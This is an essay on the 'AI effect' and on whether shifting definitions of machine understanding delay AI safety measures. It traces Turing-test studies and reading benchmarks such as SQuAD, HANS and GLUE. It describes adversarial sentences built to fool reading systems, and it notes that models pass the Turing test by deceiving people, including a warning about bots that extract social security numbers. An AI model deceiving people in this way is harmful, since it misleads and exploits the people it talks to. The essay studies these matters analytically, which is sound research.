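# Changing definitions of machine understanding and the timing of AI safety measures

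## What it means to move a definition, and how a delay could be measured

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The usual examples are arithmetic and chess, which people took as signs of a good mind until machines became better at both. Many then decided that neither had required much intelligence. For decades, this was mainly a topic for philosophers and historians of computing. It matters more in practice now because AI companies and some governments tie safety measures to what AI systems can do. If people discount each ability as soon as a machine shows it, they may also delay acting on control concerns, which are worries that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems. Whether the AI effect causes such delays is still unsettled.

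The best-known wording comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who dates it to about 1970 in *CV*, a list of his own adages and coinages. He writes that he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", though he is usually quoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". His version is about people rather than a research field. Tesler adds that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe to be unique, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter cited the saying in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, saw an odd paradox in the same habit, because other fields absorb each success and AI researchers are left with the problems they have not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people call a system mere computation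 once they understand how it works.

The mathematician Alan Turing made Brooks's point in 1948, before the field had its name. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a report from that year in which Turing wrote that our readiness to see intelligence in a thing depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. An observer who has worked out the rules of its behaviour will see none. Turing thus attributes the effect to familiarity with the mechanism, whereas Tesler attributes it to pride.

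Definitions of intelligence may also change when a skill stops being rare. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), the spread of calculating machines helped push numerical calculation out of human intelligence tests, where it had been prominent in the 1930s. The paper suggests that people reserve the word "intelligent" for exceptional abilities, and calculation stopped being exceptional once anyone could do it by pressing keys. The new standard applied to people as well, so if this explanation is right, the testers were not trying to keep machines from counting as intelligent.

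*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) offers two explanations for the repeated changes in definition. Either people unfairly change the definition to keep feeling superior, or each revision reflects a better understanding of what intelligence is. Both can be true of different cases, so the cases need to be sorted by which explanation fits.

### Meanings, benchmarks and thresholds

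People say "the goalposts moved" about three different events. A person may change what they mean by "understanding". A research community may drop a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A company or government may rewrite a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are needed.

*Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) defines two kinds of understanding. A model *functionally* understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It *consciously* understands the task if it also has subjective experience. To find out which definition a reader holds, the paper describes a hypothetical chatbot, Z, whose code and training data are open to inspection. Z excels on every language test that anyone has devised or ever will, apparently without experiencing anything. Readers who say that Z understands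 hold the functional definition and would look for an answer in increasingly difficult tests. No test score would change the minds of those who disagree, because they hold the conscious definition.

Someone who has always held the experiential view is therefore not changing their definition when they dismiss a new record. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would not equate machine with brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Good sonnets would not by themselves meet that condition. John Searle later made a similar argument about a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by following a rulebook.

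These two definitions are still too coarse for some disputes. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes behaviourists, who look only at competence, from functionalists, who ask whether the internal states play the right role, and from those who require a connection to perception and action. Functionalism in this sense requires more than Goldstein and Stanovsky's "functional" definition. Nguyen also points out that the 1956 workshop proposal that gave AI its name did not define intelligence. Researchers worked on particular abilities instead, each judged progress by the standards of their own programme, and what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded. It is often hard to prove that anyone abandoned a standard, because there was no agreed one at the start.

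Researchers can replace a benchmark without changing their view of what understanding is. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them, which leaves researchers little use for it. Goldstein and Stanovsky's example is SNLI, a 2015 collection of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators called the task "fundamental to understanding natural language". Once scores levelled off near the top, fewer and fewer researchers tested models on it, and Goldstein and Stanovsky know of no large effort to build a successor. They count this as moving the goalposts, but it is weak evidence for that, because researchers still valued the ability and went on using models trained for the task as components of larger systems.

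Capability thresholds usually form part of an if-then commitment, a promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated threshold. A company might promise that if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help, it will guard the model's files more tightly and restrict who may use the model. The company chooses tests to represent the ability, runs them on new models, and applies the safeguards when a result reaches the threshold. People who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive, or whether they ever will, can still agree on such a promise. The promise need not mention understanding, because a threshold about cyberattacks concerns what the model can do. That ought to make it less susceptible to the AI effect, although a company can still revise the ability, the tests or the safeguards.

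### Three checks, with chess and the Turing test as trials

Before anyone calls a change of standard an instance of the AI effect, three things are worth checking.

1. Did the same person or institution change the standard? If an optimist set the old bar and a sceptic set the new one, nobody has changed their mind.
2. Did the people behind the old test offer it as sufficient proof, or only as a useful step? John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called tasks such as chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for what it teaches them about other organisms. Nobody retracts anything by moving on from fruit flies.
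3. Was there a reason for the change besides the fact that a machine had passed? Leaked answers would be one, and so would the discovery of a shortcut. The reason carries more weight if somebody gave it before the machine passed.

Judged by these checks, chess is a weaker example of a moved definition than its reputation suggests. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, anticipated the argument. Because people generally think that skilful chess requires thinking, he wrote, a solution would force them either to admit the possibility of mechanized thinking or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". But others had already restricted the concept. Gonçalves reports that Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until his critics, including Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, raised objections in the second half of 1949. They found chess unimpressive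 because it follows rules, and they asked for mastery of language. The historian Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, records a similar view from the physicist Douglas Hartree, who told radio listeners that game-playing would come very near to what ordinary speech calls thinking, but that a person would still have to program every step. These critics and Hartree had ruled out chess as proof of thinking more than forty-five years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so their standards did not have to change.

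Other people's standards did move. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as former indicators of intelligence that were dropped when machines outdid people at them. It also gives a reason other than pride. Researchers used to argue that progress on a game as complex as chess was bound to produce insights and methods useful elsewhere, but it did not.

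Shannon's arithmetic helps to explain the disappointment. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Skilful play therefore seemed to require something like judgement. Deep Blue instead searched about 200 million positions a second, discarded poor lines and drew on a store of grandmaster games. Its success showed that chess could be played well without such judgement, which was a fair reason to think less of chess as a test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* attributes the reluctance to call Deep Blue intelligent more to its narrowness than to its use of brute force, since the machine could do nothing but play chess.

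The Turing test is a harder case. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and must say which is which. The players were first a man and a woman, with the man trying to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Separately, he forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Later writers turned that forecast into a pass mark of fooling the interrogator 30 per cent of the time.

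Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), and whether it passed depended on the threshold. Some versions passed as human in more than 30 per cent of games, and with one set of instructions the model did so in 49.7 per cent of 855 games. No version passed as human as often as the real humans did. The paper presents matching humans as a stricter standard than Turing's. But Turing's own question compared one error rate with another, so matching humans is arguably closer to what he asked than the 30 per cent threshold is.

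In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the actual person. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that the figure fell to 36 per cent without the persona and was 23 per cent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In the announcement, Bergen says that the result forces a rethink of what the test measures, and that it increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

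The checks weaken the charge that this statement is an example of the AI effect, although it looks like one. Bergen did not set the original standard, and he and Jones had published their doubts before a model clearly passed the test. In 2023, ELIZA outscored GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4, which suggested to them that the test was not a sensitive measure of intelligence. Bergen also argues that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, without showing any knowledge. Turing did not claim that a machine had to pass the test to count as thinking. He allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. According to Gonçalves, McCarthy and his fellow pioneer Marvin Minsky never considered running the test.

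However, Gonçalves makes the good point that Turing built the game around conversation because his critics had singled out language as what machines would never master. Gonçalves asks who, before machines mastered language, would have claimed that learning and using it requires no intelligence. The accusation of moving the definition still holds against people who treated language as the hallmark of thought and now call it a trick.

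Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That prediction has held up less well than his prediction about the imitation game. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) still finds some people who say that language models passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, others who say that they passed but are not intelligent, and others who deny that they passed.

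### Dating a delay

About seventeen months separate Jones and Bergen's study showing a machine clearing the 30 per cent mark from their study showing parity. Nobody had promised to act when a machine passed, so the gap delayed no safety measure. Measuring a delay in safety measures requires three dates: the day a model first meets the criterion as originally written, the day the responsible body declares that a model meets the criterion then in force, and the day the safeguards are working.

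A hypothetical example shows how the delay can be divided into parts. A company promises to tighten security and restrict access if a model solves at least half of a set of 200 hacking tasks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Model A solves 104 of the 200 tasks (52 per cent) and so meets the criterion as first written. |
| 1 April | The company rewrites the criterion: a model must now solve half of a new, harder set. |
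| 1 July | Model B scores between 44 and 56 per cent on the new set, depending on the run. |
| 1 September | Further testing settles on 55 per cent, and the company declares the threshold reached. |
| 1 November | The safeguards are working. |

The first and last dates are 245 days apart. The 122 days up to 1 July are delay from redefinition, the time between a model meeting the original criterion and meeting its replacement. The next 62 days are delay from uncertain measurement, when the model may have met the criterion but the evidence was inconclusive. The final 61 days are slow action, when the company had acknowledged that the model met the criterion but the safeguards were not ready.

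Adding up the intervals this way understates the rewrite's effect. Had the company kept its first criterion, declared it met on 1 March and then taken the same 61 days to act, the safeguards would have been working on 1 May. They came 184 days later because the uncertain results of July and August concerned a test that the rewrite had introduced. Only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened bears on whether redefinition *causes* delay.

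The rewrite may also have been right. Suppose that 30 of the original tasks had leaked into Model A's training data with their answers, and that the model solved all 30. Without those tasks, its score is 74 out of 170, or 44 per cent. Model A would then have met the criterion as written without having the ability it was meant to test. The 122 days would still count as delay from redefinition, but nobody would have gone without protection they needed. The third check is necessary because dates alone don't show whether a definition was changed to avoid a safety measure or to fix a flaw in the test.

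Real timelines are messier. Companies often publish a result long after they obtain it, so a public date may be months late. If a policy names an ability but no test for it, nobody can say when a model first had that ability as the policy describes it. A company can also apply safeguards as a precaution before any declaration, which makes the last interval negative.

### Precision, recall and F1

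Many scores researchers report for reading and fact extraction combine two numbers. Suppose a set of articles states 50 facts about where people were born, and a program has to extract them. It returns 40 facts, and 30 of them are correct.

Precision is the share of the program's answers that are correct: 30/40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the facts in the articles that the program found: 30/50, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean,

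F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A program that returns only five facts, all correct, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

The score also depends on what the graders accept as correct. If five of the 30 correct answers gave the right country but not the town, and the graders decide to require the town, precision drops to 0.625, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.56. Changing the marking rules can therefore change the standard as easily as changing a definition can, even when the program and any published pass mark stay the same.

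Researchers have measured precision and recall in this way since the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, which compared methods of indexing scientific documents. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* recounts their surprising result, that automatic indexing from the words in each document beat indexing by human experts. The experimenters wrote that the findings seemed to "offend against every canon on which we were trained as librarians", but they published them anyway. People sometimes accept a machine's success at skilled work even when it contradicts their training, and fixing the measure beforehand helps.

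### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis of systematic delay is that when a machine reaches a level of ability that once seemed significant, people reinterpret that level as insignificant, and companies and governments therefore apply safeguards later than they otherwise would have. Turing described part of this in 1950, when he attributed the denial that machines can think to fear of losing control. The objection he called "heads in the sand" was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope and believe that machines cannot think. He thought that people seldom say this openly but that it affects most of those who consider the matter, because they want to believe that humanity is in no danger of losing its commanding position.

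In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard explicitly links shifting definitions to the lack of public alarm. He says they are why GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test barely made the news, and why high scores on professional exams did not lead people to take up arms against the machines, as they do in films. He suggests that people in the 1990s might well have panicked if shown the same systems. This partly joking thought experiment offers no evidence that any safeguard came late. The systems also arrived step by step, so people may have stayed calm because they had grown used to them, whether or not they called them intelligent.

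One rival hypothesis is that redefinition has no effect on safety measures. People might decide on safeguards separately from their arguments about understanding. Even someone who defines understanding as requiring conscious experience can want strong safeguards on a model that breaks into computers, since the break-in does not depend on whether the model feels anything. If this hypothesis is right, the record should show many changes in definition but no relation between them and the dates on which safeguards began.

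Redefinition could also bring alarm forward. Jones and Bergen's second study is a small example. They decided that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and this narrower reading gave them a more specific danger to warn about. Jones called the test a game about lying, at which the models seem to be very good, and Bergen warned of bots that talk people out of their social security numbers. A company could likewise bring alarm forward by replacing a threshold's vague criterion with a precise one that a model meets sooner.

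A real delay may also have causes other than a changed definition. A company might wait because a competitor has not acted, because the safeguard is expensive or because nobody has built it yet. Such a delay would tend to fall between the declaration and the safeguards, where no definition is in dispute. But a company could also delay by rewriting a threshold, if competition or expense made it unwilling to do what the old wording required. Telling these cases apart requires more than dates, such as a record of why the people in charge changed the text, or a comparison with a company that faced the same pressure and left its own text alone.

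## Reading comprehension tests, from story programs to SuperGLUE

Reading tests are better documented than most of the cases people cite for the AI effect. Researchers who built a new test usually explained in print what was wrong with the previous one, and public leaderboards recorded when machines passed the human score.

### Asking a program about a story

In the 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and his students at Yale wrote programs that read short stories and answered questions about them. Stories are hard for a program because they leave out most of what happens. If John goes to a restaurant, orders lobster, pays and leaves, any reader knows that a waiter brought the lobster and that John ate it. Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that readers fill such gaps from *scripts*, their word for the usual order of events in a familiar situation. Their program SAM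 matched a story's sentences to a script and used it to fill in the missing events. A second program, QUALM, by Schank's student Wendy Lehnert, identified the kind of answer a question required, such as a cause or a goal, and looked for it in the completed story.

Lehnert concluded from this work that answering questions is the strongest possible demonstration of understanding, because a questioner can ask about any aspect of a text. Her argument depends on the questioner being free to ask anything. SAM was never tested that way, because it could read only stories that fitted the scripts its programmers had written by hand.

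In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers who name a piece of code UNDERSTAND are assuming what they need to prove. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice to call the code G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believes it understands. In 1980, Searle aimed his Chinese-room argument at story programs. When people in 2018 questioned whether a program must understand a text to answer questions about it, they were raising a doubt that was about forty years old.

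Later researchers replaced hand-written scripts with systems that learn from examples, which needed far more questions than anyone had collected. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reviews the existing tests and offers a replacement for them, because they were too small or too easy. A 1999 collection had 600 questions from school reading tests, and a 2013 one had 660 short stories with four questions each, too few to train the newer models. Other groups had made enormous collections automatically, by blanking out a name in a news summary and asking the system to restore it, but a 2016 analysis found that this took less reasoning than people had supposed and that scores were already close to the best achievable.

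### How SQuAD works, and what happened in January 2018

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. They were told to use their own words, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. One question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity", taken from a sentence that describes precipitation falling "under gravity". A system has to find that sentence, recognise that "under" introduces a cause here, and mark the answer as a *span*, an unbroken stretch of the paragraph.

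This test is much narrower than Lehnert's. Every answer appears word for word in the paragraph, so the test can't include a question about who brought John his lobster if the story never mentions a waiter.

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one a worker gave, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the accepted answer is "monsoon trough" and a system selects "movement of the monsoon trough", the exact-match score is zero. Two of the system's four words, not counting "the", are right, so precision is 0.5. It found both accepted words, so recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67.

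To get a human score, they graded one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers. People scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, and most of the mismatches were like the monsoon example, where two people agreed on the answer but highlighted slightly different words. Their best program, a simple statistical model that compared words and grammar, scored 51.0 on F1. It picked the correct sentence 79 per cent of the time but mostly failed to find the exact span.

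The reported human score on SQuAD varied. For version 1.1 of the dataset, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 82.304 on exact match and 91.221 on F1. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, reports a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, measured by a different method. These differences are larger than the margins by which companies later claimed to have beaten the human score. One system of the period scored 78.6 on exact match, which is above the first human figure but below the one for version 1.1.

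In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.65 and 82.44 on exact match, just above the human 82.304. Both were still behind people on F1. The news coverage left out such details. Mitchell lists three headlines that followed human-level scores on language tests, among them "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The two systems had picked the expected words slightly more often than a single paid worker did, in paragraphs known to contain the answer. The first public reaction was to exaggerate the result, whereas we would expect people to have played it down if the AI effect were the only force at work.

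### What the systems had learned to do

Evidence against the headline had been available for six months. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (July 2017), Jia and Liang tested whether SQuAD systems could distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only appears to. They added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph without changing the question or the correct answer.

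The method starts from a test question, such as which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. The program replaces "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the sentence it builds won't contradict the true answer. It then picks a fake answer of the right grammatical type, "Central Park", and turns the altered question into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Paid workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that would change the answer. The program then tries the remaining sentences on the system under test and keeps the one that lowers its score the most.

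When Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the test passages, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. One system had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, but it answered Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

Keeping the most damaging sentence exaggerates the drop in scores, and people's F1 also fell under that procedure, from 92.6 to 79.5. Jia and Liang therefore ran a version with one added sentence chosen at random, in which people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen systems lost about 29 on average, going by their individual scores. This is strong evidence that the systems relied heavily on matching words between the question and the paragraph.

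Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, used a simpler test. If a task requires reading, a system should fail when it is given only the question or only the passage. To avoid changing the systems, they paired passages with the wrong questions, or replaced passages with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

Several well-known datasets were weak tests of reading comprehension, because systems could often answer their questions with part of the input missing. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial stories, a system trained without the right questions was correct more than half the time. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads twenty sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the twenty-first. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, one system did slightly better without the twenty sentences.

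SQuAD passed this test easily. A leading system had an F1 of 79.1 with both the question and the passage, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question, and Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually well designed. Their finding is compatible with Jia and Liang's, because a system needs both the question and the passage to match words between them. Removing either one prevents word-matching as well as comprehension. The experiment shows that the system needed both inputs, but not whether it matched words or understood the passage.

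The most precise of these studies, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), concerns the task SNLI made popular, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues guessed that a system might pick up three rules of thumb from its training examples, then built a test set, HANS, on which those rules give wrong answers half the time.

| Rule of thumb | First sentence | What the rule wrongly infers |
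|---|---|---|
| A sentence implies anything made from its own words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| A sentence implies any unbroken string of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A sentence implies every complete clause inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

They had good reason to suspect these rules. In MNLI, a training collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they found that the first rule gives the right answer on 2,158 pairs and fails on only 261, so a system that adopted it would lose very little accuracy.

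McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. BERT got about 84 per cent of MNLI's own test questions right. On HANS, all four systems were nearly perfect where the rules happened to work, but where the rules failed they mostly scored under 10 per cent, although guessing would have given 50. BERT always wrongly classified sentences like "the doctor saw the lawyer" as implying "the lawyer saw the doctor".

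Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76 per cent accuracy and three linguists 97 per cent. But the workers made about as many mistakes when the right answer was yes as when it was no, which is not what people following these rules would do.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like sentence pairs to the training data, about 8 per cent of its original size, and most of the failures disappeared. BERT's score on MNLI rose slightly. When they left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled a few of them and failed completely on others, so it had partly memorised patterns. Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that such systems couldn't do the task. A shortcut had worked well on the original training data, and it worked less well once the new pairs were added. Rajpurkar's group likewise noted that models trained on examples similar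 to Jia and Liang's were no longer easily fooled by them.

The old shortcut tests provide limited evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026, because the two groups published their data years ago and a recent model may have seen it during training. A high score might reflect practice on those particular tricks, though a low one would still be informative. New sentences built to expose the same shortcuts would be better evidence.

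### SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Researchers released another three prominent tests between April 2018 and May 2019. The SQuAD rows below give exact-match scores, and the rows for the other two tests give averages over several tasks.

| Test | Released | Human score | Best system tested for the release | Human score passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | June 2016 | 77.0, then 82.3 for version 1.1 | 40.4 | January 2018 |
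| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1, measured in 2019 | 70.0 | Between 24 May and early July 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.9 | 63.4 | 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 71.5 | January 2021 |

SQuAD 2.0 was designed to fix a flaw in the original SQuAD. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) acknowledged that systems had passed the human exact-match score, but wrote that these systems were "still far from true language understanding". They traced the problem to the decision to give every SQuAD question an answer in the paragraph, which let a system choose whichever span seemed most related to the question without checking whether the text supported it.

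They therefore had workers write 53,775 questions that looked answerable from the accompanying paragraph but were not. One paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Asked to name the 1937 treaty, a system should decline to answer, but one that only matches words will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The best system they tested had an F1 of 85.8 on the old questions and 66.3 on the new version, where people scored 89.5. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9 on the new version, so the system's score was closer to that than to the human score.

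The gap was wider partly because they changed how they measured people. For the old test they had scored one worker's answer, which they now said had probably understated human ability. For the new one they took a majority vote over about five answers per question. The vote is arguably a fairer measure of what people can do, but it also raised the human score that machines had to match.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, to reward systems that could handle many language tasks instead of one. They combined nine existing tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another, and averaged the results into a single score. One task is a reworked SQuAD, in which the system decides whether a given sentence contains the answer to a question. This removed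 the guarantee of an answer two months before SQuAD 2.0 did. Another of the nine, MNLI, contained the shortcuts that McCoy and colleagues exposed the following year.

GLUE had no overall human score when it came out. Thirteen months later, Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported a human score of 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave paid workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then scored the majority vote of five workers. By then, the best system score had risen from 70.0 to 83.9.

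Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate, with good reason. On one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1. BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, while Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions for the workers that matched the official answers. BERT may just have learned the habits of the people who labelled the data. On examples where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later argued more generally that the human baselines on such tests are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance.

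By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4 on GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) concluded in *SuperGLUE* that the test was no longer suitable for measuring progress. Their eight-task replacement keeps the two hardest tasks from GLUE, one of them based on Winograd schemas, and adds longer passages and question answering. They chose the new tasks from about 30 proposals, partly by running BERT on each and dropping those it did too well on. This in effect applied Tesler's remark that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for measuring progress, but it is a much weaker way to find out what understanding consists of.

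Wang and colleagues expected the remaining gap of nearly 20 points between machines and humans on SuperGLUE to be hard to close. In January 2021, about twenty months after the benchmark's first release, systems from Microsoft and Google scored just above 90, passing the human score of 89.8.

### Benchmark names, and the missing definition

Mitchell argues that McDermott's complaint applies to tests as well as programs. Tests such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" are named after the skills their creators hope to measure. But Mitchell says the tests cover only limited versions of those skills, and systems can score well on many of them by using shortcuts. Given such a name, a journalist might understandably report that machines now understand language better than people when a system beats the human score. Mitchell says these names mislead experts too.

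*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) makes a related criticism of GLUE and SuperGLUE. It argues that presenting a collection of tasks as an evaluation of *general* understanding suggests that success on them is at least progress towards a complete solution. Researchers came to treat the scores as a general marker of progress in the field. Wang and colleagues, however, wrote of measuring progress *towards* general-purpose technology and never offered a score as proof that it had arrived, but this qualification was repeated less widely than the benchmarks' name.

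In Mitchell's view, the test was misdescribed from the start, so correcting the description later is not a retreat. Her argument explains the pattern in reading tests well, though it would be less convincing from a critic who had accepted the description until a machine passed the test.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, blame the way researchers design the tests. They accept the question-and-answer format, but object that designers respond to each success by looking for harder questions, without first deciding what a reader of the text ought to know. They compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look difficult. Question writers also tend to skip what seems obvious to them, which may be exactly what a machine doesn't know.

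Dunietz and colleagues propose a definition of comprehension for short stories. A reader should know where people and things are, in what order events happen, how one event physically causes another, and why the characters act as they do. For the last two, the reader has to explain why something happened *instead of* an alternative. Suppose a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A full explanation of why he ran back in would include that he would have got wet if he had stayed out, that he would be dry indoors, and that dogs generally prefer to be dry.

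They tried the idea on XLNet, then one of the strongest language models, which had scored about 82 per cent on RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school students. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two RACE stories to cover their definition. XLNet answered 37 per cent correctly, compared with 96 per cent for people and 15 per cent for guessing. Each question had at least two forms, and when only questions answered correctly in every form counted, people still scored 93 per cent while XLNet fell to 20 per cent.

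This was a small pilot with two stories, one model and two human test-takers, and the wrong options were written to tempt a system that matches words. Still, it shows that a model could score well on an examination despite having a poor grasp of the same stories. Dunietz and colleagues also conceded that their argument would be moot if existing systems did well, a risk that critics of machine understanding often avoid. However, they describe the definition as a minimum, so meeting it would not prove that a later model understands.

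The 2020 proposal by Dunietz and colleagues restored an old requirement, which complicates the view that standards for machine understanding only move further out of reach. They cite Schank and Abelson, who in 1977 named causes, plans and goals as crucial to understanding a story. SQuAD had dropped most of that requirement so that the test could be large and easy to mark. Machines had never met it outside a few hand-built scripts.

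Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid the dispute by no longer trying to measure "intelligence". They would score a model by its expected performance over a broad range of tasks, and let the range change as people's uses for models change. Researchers could then retire an old test without claiming that it had failed to capture some inner quality. But someone would still have to choose and weight the tasks, and that person could change the standard without changing any definition.

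### Repair or saturation?

People who worked on the original tests also helped change the standard in both main replacements. Rajpurkar and Liang worked on both versions of SQuAD, and all six creators of GLUE also worked on SuperGLUE.

None of them had offered the earlier test as sufficient proof of understanding. In 2016 Rajpurkar and colleagues called SQuAD a step towards natural language understanding and "a good challenge problem". Their program did worse as the grammar of the question diverged from that of the answer, while people did not. They suggested using this difference to check whether a system was generalising in the right way, an early acknowledgement that the overall score would not be enough.

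The two tests were replaced for different reasons. SQuAD 2.0 addressed a flaw that researchers had found and published before January 2018, and Jia and Liang, who had demonstrated the flaw, helped build the new version. This is a nearly ideal example of a justified change.

SuperGLUE was created mainly because GLUE had become saturated. Its creators said that GLUE left too little headroom, and they chose the new tasks for their difficulty. They knew of flaws, citing McCoy and colleagues among others, but did not design the new test around them. Two facts nevertheless count against calling SuperGLUE an instance of the AI effect. First, Nangia and Bowman, who both worked on SuperGLUE, reported that they had prepared it in May 2019, when the best system still scored 3.2 points below people on GLUE. Second, GLUE had always included a separate set of sentences for diagnosing errors, on which the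 best systems of 2019 scored 0.42 on a correlation scale where experts averaged 0.80. The creators could therefore point to a weakness they had measured from the start when they said that GLUE's larger goals remained unmet.

Goldstein and Stanovsky see such replacements as part of a seventy-year habit of moving the goalposts. But their functional definition requires a machine to match a human expert, and the human scores that machines beat on SQuAD and GLUE came from paid workers with little or no training. On GLUE's grammar task, these workers scored 66.4, while linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3. On HANS, the gap between workers and linguists was 21 points. A system could therefore beat the published human score on these tests and still fall short of functional understanding as Goldstein and Stanovsky define it.

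The charge of shifting standards has more force against the field's habit of never setting an end point. Nobody said in 2016 what result on which test would count as comprehension. Rajpurkar and colleagues could say in 2018 that machines were far from true understanding, and Dunietz and colleagues could say in 2020 that reading comprehension was far from solved, without contradicting anything either group had promised. Each group had good evidence at the time, but without an agreed end point, researchers could have made similar statements after any score.

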